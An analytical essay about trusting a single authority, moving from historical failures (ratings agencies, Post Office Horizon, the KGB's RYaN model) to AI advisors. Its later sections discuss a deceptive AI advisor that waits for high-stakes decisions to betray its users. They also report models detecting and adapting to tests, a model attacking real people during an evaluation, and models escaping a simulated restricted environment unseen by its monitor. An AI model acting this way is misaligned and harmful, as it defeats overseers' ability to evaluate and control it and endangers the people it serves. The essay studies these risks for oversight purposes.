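Ordinary financial regulation protected the credit-rating agencies, much as a dictator had protected Lysenko. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Over several decades, American regulators wrote ratings into the rules about which assets banks, insurers and other institutions could hold and how much capital they needed. An investor who thought the agencies were wrong still had to follow rules based on their opinions.

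Before 2008 the agencies were rating large numbers of securities made from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell the right to the payments in slices, with the lowest slice absorbing the first losses. Low-rated slices were hard to sell, so banks pooled those too, in products called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and most of the result received a triple-A rating. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. (Congress set up the commission to investigate the causes of the crisis.)

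Pooling risky bonds can produce a safe bond only if they do not all default together. Suppose a CDO holds five bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and its top slice loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance is about one in three million. If the bonds would all default together because of a single event, such as a national fall in house prices, the chance is one in 20. The agencies' models allowed for some connection between defaults, but far too little.

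Few investors could inspect thousands of mortgages, and many did not want to. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report describes foreign investors looking for debt that was almost as safe as American government bonds but paid slightly more. The banks that created the mortgage securities also paid for the ratings, and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating they got. From 2002 to 2007, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion a year to more than $6 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the two biggest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, had let Wall Street influence their analysis for the sake of that revenue.

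Both rating agencies ignored internal warnings about the mortgage market, according to Insurance Journal (2011). National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS* describes emails in which employees acknowledged that their ratings would not hold. In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), Weill, who was Moody's chief credit officer for these products, told the commission that in early 2007 the firm believed the mortgage securities it rated had sufficient protection. Investors who bought the bonds lost money whether or not the firm believed this, and both accounts may be true, since a large firm can keep an official belief that many of its employees have given up.

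Homeowners began defaulting in large numbers in 2006, and the missing payments soon made it clear that the ratings were wrong. In July 2007 the two agencies downgraded huge numbers of mortgage securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the commission's final report. The Senate investigators called the July downgrades the most immediate cause of the financial crisis. Correcting the ratings did great damage because so many institutions had relied on them. A society that suddenly learned its AI advisor was unsound could face a similar shock, because it would have to reconsider thousands of decisions at once.

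The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. But according to Insurance Journal, it did little about the conflict of interest, and companies still pay for the ratings their products need.

### Horizon and the British courts

Most British post offices are small branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If it showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference, and could also prosecute them itself for theft or false accounting.

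English law once required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked unless there was evidence that it had not. The change seemed sensible because most computers work most of the time and proving it in every case was a nuisance. But a sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge the presumption needed technical records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

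A reliable system can still produce many false accusations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12,000 branches use a system with a one in 10,000 chance of creating a serious false shortfall at any given branch in any given month. Over 15 years it would create about 216 false shortfalls, and each person accused would have to dispute the output of a system that was right 99.99 per cent of the time.

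Courts convicted hundreds of people based on figures from the Post Office's Horizon IT system. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that the affair may have led at least 13 people to kill themselves. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) describes harm ranging from having to repay small sums to going to prison for crimes people had not committed. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, attributes the suffering to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon".

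Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters who reported problems that nobody else was having them. This kept each of them from learning that others had the same evidence. In 2012 the Post Office hired independent forensic accountants to investigate, but it ended their work in 2015 after they became critical. The inquiry concluded that senior staff either knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, admits that it did not listen to postmasters.

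The correction began when sub-postmasters found one another. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published some of their stories in 2009, and 555 people later sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, 20 years after the first installations, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once in 2024, a few months after a television drama made the case famous. The inquiry had held 226 days of hearings and reviewed more than 270,000 documents by the time it published the first volume of its report, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that a number of postmasters had died without receiving full redress.

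### RYaN and the fear of an American attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American government was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB made detecting such a strike its highest priority, in a programme that became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) gives a detailed American account. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote it as a secret review, and the US government declassified it in 2015.

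According to the review, the KGB had been using a computer model since 1979 to compare Soviet and American power. The model reportedly combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. On its scale, American power was 100. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country, reportedly received results every month.

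The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and it gave them a number for something very confusing. The KGB had also told them that it could no longer assess the balance of power without the model. But KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. The model could estimate American strength, and no amount of data about that could show whether the assumption was true.

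Moscow told its officers abroad to watch for signs of war at places such as banks, slaughterhouses and blood-donation centres. From February 1983 they had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The political officers in London who worked on RYaN did not believe an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief, but the office still sent what Moscow wanted. When it passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. The office marked another report "of strategic importance", although the story came from a British newspaper. Reports like these reached Moscow without context and made the leaders more afraid, so they asked for more.

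In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which it practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode in 1990, thought that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a real attack. But it could not determine how much the KGB's computer model of the strategic balance had influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence of military plans based on the model.

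Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using the records of Soviet allies, that the danger is largely a myth. In autumn 1983 RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the central decisions had yet to be made, and RYaN's managers did not settle on a final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The first Politburo meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business.

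The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has found Soviet papers suggesting that the fear was real and reached the Politburo, but it agrees that there is no evidence of an imminent launch. Miles argues convincingly that the computer did not bring the world to the brink of nuclear war in November 1983, but his evidence does less to undermine the account of the London office. That account relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, though the Soviet papers support his description of what Moscow ordered.

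American analysts may have been overconfident in the other direction. In 1984 they told the president that they strongly believed Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the analysts should have set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour, with its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If Miles is right, the analysts' conclusion was largely correct, but the board's advice would still be good because nobody in Washington could be sure of that at the time.

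RYaN lost its influence when no attack came and the leaders who had feared one most died or lost their posts. In January 1985 the acting head of the London office tried to discuss RYaN with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with an expletive. But the programme continued until 1991.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow that watched for American missile launches by satellite. The computer system reported that five missiles were on their way, and he had only minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. His orders were to pass it up the chain of command, as RFE/RL recounts, but he reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

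*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) credits Petrov's intuition, but he also had reasons to doubt the warning. He could check it against ground radar, which showed nothing, and against his expectation that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The KGB officers in London also had good independent evidence, since they could see that Britain was not preparing for war. But Moscow had asked them for signs of an attack and rewarded them for finding some.

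Petrov may not have been the last safeguard. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation required confirmation from several sources, according to an article quoted on RallyPoint. Petrov later said he was neither rewarded nor punished.

### What the cases have in common

In each of these cases, some people doubted the source. Soviet plant breeders continued to use genetics, rating analysts expressed doubts in emails, Post Office managers had reason to know about Horizon's errors, and KGB officers in London complained to their chief. Most of them kept doing what was expected because agreement was safer or paid better. An official today who privately doubts an AI advisor but follows its recommendations would have the same effect as one who fully trusts it.

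The penalties for disagreeing ranged from execution to a lost contract. The milder ways of protecting a source from disagreement are more relevant to AI advice in a democracy. For example, a regulator might require banks to consult an approved system, or a court might treat following its advice as proof of reasonable care. Each rule would be defensible, as the presumption about computers was, but would also discourage people from disagreeing with the system.

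Openness about an advisor's incentives may not be enough to protect the people who rely on its advice. Everyone in finance knew who paid the rating agencies for their ratings, but this knowledge did not help much, because the rules made ratings hard to avoid and few investors had a better way to judge the bonds.

Correcting these errors required something the source did not control. Lysenko's critics had support from physicists, and geneticists in other countries discovered the structure of DNA, which made his ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. Mortgage defaults showed that the rating agencies were wrong, and the High Court ruled against the Post Office. RYaN is a less clear case, since Soviet views changed partly because events did not match the leaders' fears and partly because new leaders replaced them.

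### Smallpox and the problem of choosing cases

Four failures are not enough to show that relying on one source usually ends badly, because people remember failures as warnings and take successes for granted. For example, hardly anyone writes about the small group of institutions that keep the world's clocks in agreement.

The eradication of smallpox is a stronger counterexample. When the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting at least ten million people a year and killing perhaps two million. National governments carried out most of the campaign, but a small team in Geneva guided the strategy and set standards for vaccines and reporting. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Dozens of rival strategies would probably have done worse, since the virus could spread again from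 any country that failed to eliminate it.

The campaign's leaders were also unusually willing to hear that they were wrong. The campaign first emphasized mass vaccination. In Nigeria in late 1966, a team led by William Foege did not have enough vaccine for that, so it traced cases and vaccinated the people around them, and the outbreak stopped. The campaign then made this method central to its strategy. Later it offered rewards to anyone who reported a case, so people could earn money by showing that it had missed one. Independent commissions searched for remaining cases before certifying that a country was free of the disease.

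The cases here cannot establish that concentrated authority works when it welcomes criticism. Suppose 100 societies each relied on one authority, 10 of these authorities failed disastrously, and all 10 had punished their critics. If 9 of the 90 successful authorities had also punished critics, then 10 of the 19 that punished critics failed, more than half. If 81 of the successful ones had punished critics, then 10 of 91 failed, hardly above the overall rate of 10 in 100. A historian who studied only the 10 failures could not tell these situations apart.

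The historical record is also biased in the other direction, which may make correction look more dependable than it is. We can recognise a failed authority only if someone eventually exposed it, so every known case includes a correction. A society that never discovered its mistake would appear in the records as a success, and if an authority's failure ended civilisation, nobody would be left to record it.

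The stories also become neater with retelling. Torigian (2021) points out in *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, that many famous Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate. For instance, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev probably never banged his shoe on a table at the United Nations. Anyone who wants to warn about computers and nuclear weapons has a reason to prefer the most frightening version of RYaN.

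### How an AI advisor would differ

Unlike Lysenko, AI advisors can be good at their work. His central claims were false from the beginning, whereas the best AI forecasters now do about as well as superforecasters on ordinary questions. His case is therefore a poor reason for a government to refuse their help. Horizon is a closer parallel, because it was right about most branches on most days. That reliability made people who had found real errors harder to believe, and they would have been even harder to believe if the system had been more accurate.

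AI advisors can also be easier to investigate than Lysenko was under Stalin, because investigators could question a copy of the AI without the leader it advises present. If a government had kept the exact version of its AI advisor and the data the advisor received, investigators could rerun a disputed recommendation in an afternoon. But Horizon was software too, and the sub-postmasters spent years trying to get the information they needed.

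A less reassuring difference is that software does not die. Stalin's death weakened Lysenko, and RYaN faded after Andropov and his defence minister died, but nobody had planned either change as a way to correct mistakes. A government could replace its AI advisor at any time, but it would have to decide to do so, and it might consult the advisor first.

The largest difference may be who is left to object. Several communist countries adopted Lysenko's biology, but geneticists elsewhere continued their work, and Soviet scientists could eventually return to it. If every country used the same AI advisor, foreign scientists would probably share its mistakes. So might a judge who used it to summarise the arguments, or a public inquiry that used it to sort through 270,000 documents, even if nobody involved was dishonest or afraid.

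Such complete reliance on one system is an extreme case, and today's market has several competing developers. Even in that case, failed crops and unpaid loans would expose some bad advice. In these earlier societies, such correction came too late for many people, but the societies survived to benefit from it. If an advisor wrongly approved a technology that could kill everyone, the catastrophe might be the first clear evidence of the mistake.

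## Whether a good track record can justify trust in the gravest decisions

The advisor's record may look excellent until such a mistake happens. Suppose a minister has followed its advice on budgets, hospitals and flood defences for ten years and has seldom regretted it. She then has to decide whether to believe a report of a missile launch, and the advisor tells her that the report is genuine. She has no time to study its reasoning, so her trust has to rest mainly on those ten years.

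In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a modern version, in which two experts disagree and a layperson has to decide which to believe. The layperson can ask who is paying each expert, or how many others in the field agree, but Goldman thinks the experts' past results may be the best evidence.

Goldman argues that people who cannot judge an expert's present answer can still judge some of the expert's earlier ones, because a question that once required a specialist can later become easy to answer. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic's repair has worked.

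Luck is a poor explanation for repeated success when there are many possible answers. A doctor chooses one medicine from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find a series of steps that would work among indefinitely many possible ones. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something, even if the layperson never learns what it is.

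This argument justifies a good deal of trust in AI advisors, and governments can apply it more easily to them than to human experts. Goldman points out that a juror cannot look up the records of rival expert witnesses. A government, however, can store every answer its AI advisor gives and compare it with what happened.

### How many good answers are enough

Suppose the advisor has answered *n* questions without a serious failure, and each answer has the same small, independent chance *p* of one. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left is about 3/*n*, so after 3,000 answers without a serious failure, the advisor could still fail about once in every 1,000.

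A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one failure over 100 grave decisions. To justify a figure of 1 per cent, an advisor would need a record of about 30,000 good answers in comparable cases.

| Good answers, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a failure in 100 grave decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
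| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% |

A lasting end to the time of perils might require an advisor with at most a one in 20,000 chance of failing in a century. The last row matches that standard if each century brings 100 decisions in which failure would be catastrophic. A single failure on record raises the number of answers the government needs, for example from 3,000 to about 4,700 to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000.

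Engineers faced this problem long before governments had AI advisors. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is not unreasonably strict, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

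Testing cannot confirm that a system has an extremely low failure rate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Someone running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and someone running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

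According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for some time without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, it has an even chance of running as long again before it fails. If the same holds for answers instead of hours, an advisor with 3,000 good answers has an even chance of failing in the next 3,000 and about a 3 per cent chance of failing in the next 100. For those 100 answers, 9.5 per cent is a cautious upper limit and 3 per cent is closer to a best guess, but both are high when one failure could be final.

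More confidence has to come from something besides the record. Engineers can often build a structure to withstand much more stress than it will normally meet. They can't give software such a margin, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, not under an identifiable strain. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. American telephone switches reportedly met their target of no more than three minutes of lost service a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

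A track record also covers only one version of a program. Fixing a fault can introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the fix except another long run without failure. AI developers make far larger changes to their models, often several times a year.

Developers can appeal to the good behaviour of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives this as one of several reasons to think its models are unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment. But if a developer's methods have produced eight trustworthy advisors out of eight, and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for this situation gives the ninth only a nine in ten chance of being trustworthy. One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

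### When the next decision is unlike the others

The calculation so far treats all answers alike. Suppose the minister's advisor has given 3,000 good answers, of which 2,990 concerned budgets, hospitals and floods and 10 concerned possible wars or dangerous viruses. Taken alone, the ten grave cases rule out only a failure rate above about 26 per cent. The other 2,990 are some evidence of how the advisor would handle grave cases, since one that could not make sense of a budget would probably be bad at judging a missile warning too, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is.

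Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in engineering. Test results predict a program's reliability only if the tests resemble its actual use, and engineers had no way to use a program's reliability in one environment to work out its reliability in another. Moving from floods to wars is a large change of environment, because an enemy may try to mislead the advisor.

Waiting for enough grave cases is impractical, because even a government that faced one such decision every week would need nearly 600 years to collect 30,000. Many of the cases would also be impossible to score, because people may prevent a disaster by acting on the forecast, which they could not do with Goldman's eclipse.

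Forecasts of small risks are hard to score even when nobody acts to reduce those risks. Suppose the advisor estimates a one in 1,000 chance of an accident at a laboratory this year, and no accident happens. That would also be the likely result if the true chance were one in 100. Observers would need about 300 such forecasts without an accident to rule out the higher figure.

### An advisor that waits

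These failures are all accidental. An advisor that intended to betray its users, whether for its own ends or for someone who had taken control of it, would have good reason to avoid accidents. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, had to do his KGB job well enough to keep it, or he would have been no use to Britain. Similarly, a deceptive advisor could give good advice about floods to gain a say in decisions about war.

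Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, shows how little the record then helps. The minister multiplies the odds that her advisor is deceptive by the ratio of the chance that a deceptive advisor would produce this record to the chance that an honest one would. Suppose she begins with a 5 per cent suspicion, or odds of 1 to 19. If both kinds of advisor would be equally likely to produce the record, the ratio is 1, and her suspicion stays at 5 per cent whether the record contains 3,000 good answers or three million.

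A track record can expose a clumsy deceiver. If a deceptive advisor gave itself away once in every 1,000 answers on average, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 undetected. If honest advisors always had clean records, a clean record of that length would cut the minister's suspicion from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But if honest advisors make occasional mistakes and deceivers take more care, an unusually long clean record could count slightly against an advisor.

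The risk of ordinary error grows as the minister makes more decisions, because each one brings a new chance of a mistake. The 5 per cent chance that the advisor is waiting to deceive the minister doesn't grow with each decision, because the advisor is either waiting or not. But success doesn't reduce it either, so once the record has made ordinary errors look rare, most of the remaining risk may come from deception.

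This argument assumes that the advisor can tell when it is being tested or when a decision is too minor to be worth a betrayal. If it often guessed wrong, it would sometimes betray someone during a test, and the testers would see it.

### Test awareness in late 2026

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published evidence that some models consider whether they are being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one alignment evaluation, according to a summary by the Chinese news outlet ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

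A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does, so Anthropic also examined its models' internal activity during audits. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. The post complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters because the model's record will look too good if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and too bad if it becomes reckless because nothing seems real.

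In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 recklessly attempted a cyberattack against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An advisor with this habit might mistake a real missile warning for an exercise.

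Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed the scenario wasn't real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence under the same conditions, because a model that knows it is being tested may have a reason to behave well. A clean record is made up of good behaviour, so test awareness weakens it more than it weakens evidence of bad behaviour.

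Developers who read a model's written reasoning might also catch a deceptive model that is waiting to act. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

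Recent models' reasoning is harder to monitor, partly because they need to write less of it down. Ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out of their written reasoning whatever testers tell them to omit, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

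AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

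AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. An AI might need very little reasoning to deceive a minister, since putting the risk of war at 5 per cent instead of 30 could be enough.

### Questions about the past

Grave decisions are rare today, but history contains many. Developers could use Forethought's idea of training a model only on older text, say from before 1935, and immediately score its forecasts of the next 90 years. The model would also be less likely to recognize that it was being tested, because its training text would not mention AI evaluations.

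For the same reason, the 1935 model would differ from the one that advises the minister, which has read a great deal about AI and how people test it. Good results from the 1935 model would show that a way of training produces good forecasts, but not that a modern model trained in a similar way was honest. The developers would also have to keep out every later preface and wrongly dated document, since even a few could let the model recall an outcome instead of forecasting it.

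The supply of historical cases is also limited. If historians found 300 separate crises grave enough to use, an AI advisor with a perfect score on them could still have a failure rate of one in 100, which would mean a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 grave decisions. This estimate is optimistic because many crises arose from the same few rivalries and are not independent.

History also records the result of only one choice in each crisis. Examiners could score a forecast that the Cuban missile crisis would end without nuclear war, but not advice to invade Cuba, because nobody invaded. A model that always predicted that nuclear powers would step back from nuclear war would have a perfect score since 1945. Examiners could not tell from the record whether a model understood why those powers stepped back or had merely learned that they always do.

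### Thousands of invented crises

Testers can make up for the shortage of real crises by inventing them. This works better for advisors than for aircraft controls, because grave questions reach an advisor less often. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to reach the aircraft standard. If it received one input a month and each test still took a tenth of a second, the time would fall to 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test than this, and that testers must also check whether each answer is correct. Still, testers with enough copies of a cabinet's advisor could probably put 30,000 invented crises to it within weeks.

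In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and accept that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the test itself, including whether the simulation is faithful and whether the method of marking can be trusted.

An AI advisor's responses to invented crises would be particularly difficult to mark. Testers can specify what an aircraft's controls should do, but somebody has to judge whether an advisor was right to recommend waiting for more evidence of an attack. If another AI model does the judging, it may make the same mistake as the advisor. A large number of trials can also be misleading. If testers produce 30,000 crises by changing the names and dates in 300 stories, they may learn little more than they would from the original 300.

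How well these trials can expose a deceptive advisor depends on how often it mistakes an invented crisis for a real one. Suppose it gives treacherous advice only when it is sure that a crisis is real, and one invented crisis in 1,000 convinces it. In 30,000 trials it would give treacherous advice about 30 times, and testers who could recognise bad advice would almost certainly catch it. If no invented crisis ever convinces it, it will appear honest in all 30,000 trials. A patient deceiver could wait for evidence that testers would struggle to fake, such as months of consistent news, market prices and satellite images from around the world.

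### Examining the model itself

An honest advisor and a deceptive one might give identical answers but work differently inside. Examining a model's internal activity could therefore help distinguish them when more answers cannot. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for signs of test awareness in this activity instead of asking the model whether it is being tested. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who looked inside a Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

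According to the same essay, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that evaluators need access to models' internals. It points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires evaluation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers.

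Even an imperfect examination can greatly reduce suspicion of an advisor. Suppose it detects 80 per cent of deceptive advisors and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest ones. If the minister's advisor passes, her suspicion that it is deceptive falls from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But if the examination actually detects only 30 per cent of deceivers, her suspicion falls only to 3.9 per cent. Repeating it would add little, because a deceiver that passed once would probably pass again.

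The detection rate is uncertain because researchers have to measure it on models they have deliberately given hidden goals. Taylor, lead author of AISI's technical report, has written in a personal capacity that examiners can usually find such goals if the model is aware of them, partly by inspecting its internals. Taylor adds that this may be an easy period for oversight, and that more capable models could be much harder to examine.

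### Raising the stakes in steps

A government could also consult its advisor on more serious decisions one level at a time, beginning with those it could reverse. Each level would add real cases to the advisor's record, and each new decision would be fairly close to earlier ones. Engineers build trust in a similar way when they make small changes to proven designs. This approach protects well against an advisor that is competent at easy questions and poor at hard ones, because its mistakes would probably appear while the country could still recover from them.

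How much a good track record should reduce suspicion of deception depends on how long a deceiver would wait to strike. Suppose there are ten levels, and the minister starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that her advisor is deceptive. If a deceptive advisor is equally likely to strike at any level, good behaviour through the first nine lowers that chance to about 0.5 per cent. But if every deceptive advisor would wait for the tenth level, the chance is still 5 per cent when she reaches it.

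The government could make waiting riskier for a deceptive advisor by replacing its advisors often and without notice. A deceiver that might be gone next month has a reason to act early, when it can do less damage. But each replacement starts a new record, which makes it harder to collect the thousands of cases needed to rule out ordinary errors. The policy would also do little against a company that had made its models loyal to itself, because the company could do the same with each successor.

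Smaller crises can never fully show a government whether to trust its advisor in the gravest ones. The government can learn how the advisor behaves in border clashes and minor outbreaks, but an advisor that wants to take control of the country may have nothing to gain by misbehaving in either.

### What the record can support

When the missile report arrives, the minister has had ten years of good advice from her AI advisor. That record is strong evidence that the advisor is competent at the questions it has answered often, but weaker evidence that it can judge a missile warning. It gives her almost no reason to rule out that the advisor has been waiting for a crisis like this one to mislead her.

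She might still be right to believe it. Suppose her officials misjudge such reports 20 per cent of the time. If the advisor has a 5 per cent chance of being deceptive and otherwise a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that it misleads her is about 6 per cent. Most of that is the chance of deception, which she estimated from what she knows about how the advisor was built and examined. If that chance were 25 per cent, her officials would be the better choice, even with the same ten years of good advice from the advisor.

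The evidence she needs also depends on which way the advice could go wrong. Mistaken advice to close a virus laboratory may delay a vaccine by a year, while mistaken advice to open one could lead to a pandemic. A few thousand good answers might justify closing the laboratory on the advisor's word alone, but opening it should require an independent inspection. A deceptive advisor could exploit this rule by raising false alarms about laboratories doing useful work, but the government would have a chance to discover the deception and reopen them.

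## Whether later generations can still check the advice

An independent inspection of the laboratory requires engineers who can find a ventilation fault that the advisor missed. The minister can hire such engineers because many learned the work before AI systems began to do it, but her successors in a hundred years may not be able to.

### How people lose the ability to check

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants where computers were taking over work that operators had done by hand. The operators stayed to watch the computers and step in when something went wrong.

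When a reliable computer runs a plant, its operators get little practice and their skills fade. An experienced operator can move the plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, but after years of watching a screen he may overshoot and overcorrect like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether strange readings come from a fault in the plant or from his own handling. He becomes worse at noticing faults too, because that requires knowing what the plant should be doing. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep a close watch for more than about half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens.

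Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that nobody could expect later operators to have those skills. People acquire this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. If they learn it only in a classroom, they understand little of it and soon forget it. A teacher who has never run a plant by hand can teach only the classroom part.

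An advisor could be so reliable that the people checking it hardly ever see it fail. If one in 1,000 of its safety reports contains a serious mistake, an engineer who reviews 50 reports a year for 40 years will see about two such mistakes in her career. If the rate improves to one in 10,000, about four in five such engineers will retire without seeing any.

If each generation keeps 80 per cent of the previous one's ability to check the advice, about a third is left after five generations. The table uses invented rates throughout to compare this case with a slower loss, and with a society that loses skill just as fast but restores 10 percentage points in every generation through training.

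| Generations | Each keeps 80% | Each keeps 95% | Each keeps 80%, training restores 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 76% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 55% |

With training, ability settles at 50 per cent instead of falling towards zero, because at that level each generation regains the 10 points it loses.

Losing the ability to check advice would matter less if the advisor kept improving. If today's experts catch 90 per cent of its serious mistakes and later ones catch only 30 per cent, the share that gets past them rises from 10 to 70 per cent. The advisor would then have to make one-seventh as many serious mistakes to leave people no worse off. Greater competence might well reduce ordinary mistakes that much, but it does not by itself make capture or deception rarer.

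### Evidence from medicine

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. To measure it, researchers have to compare how well people decide without AI after using it for a while with how well they would have decided if they had never used it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out this comparison and describes the evidence as still at an early stage.

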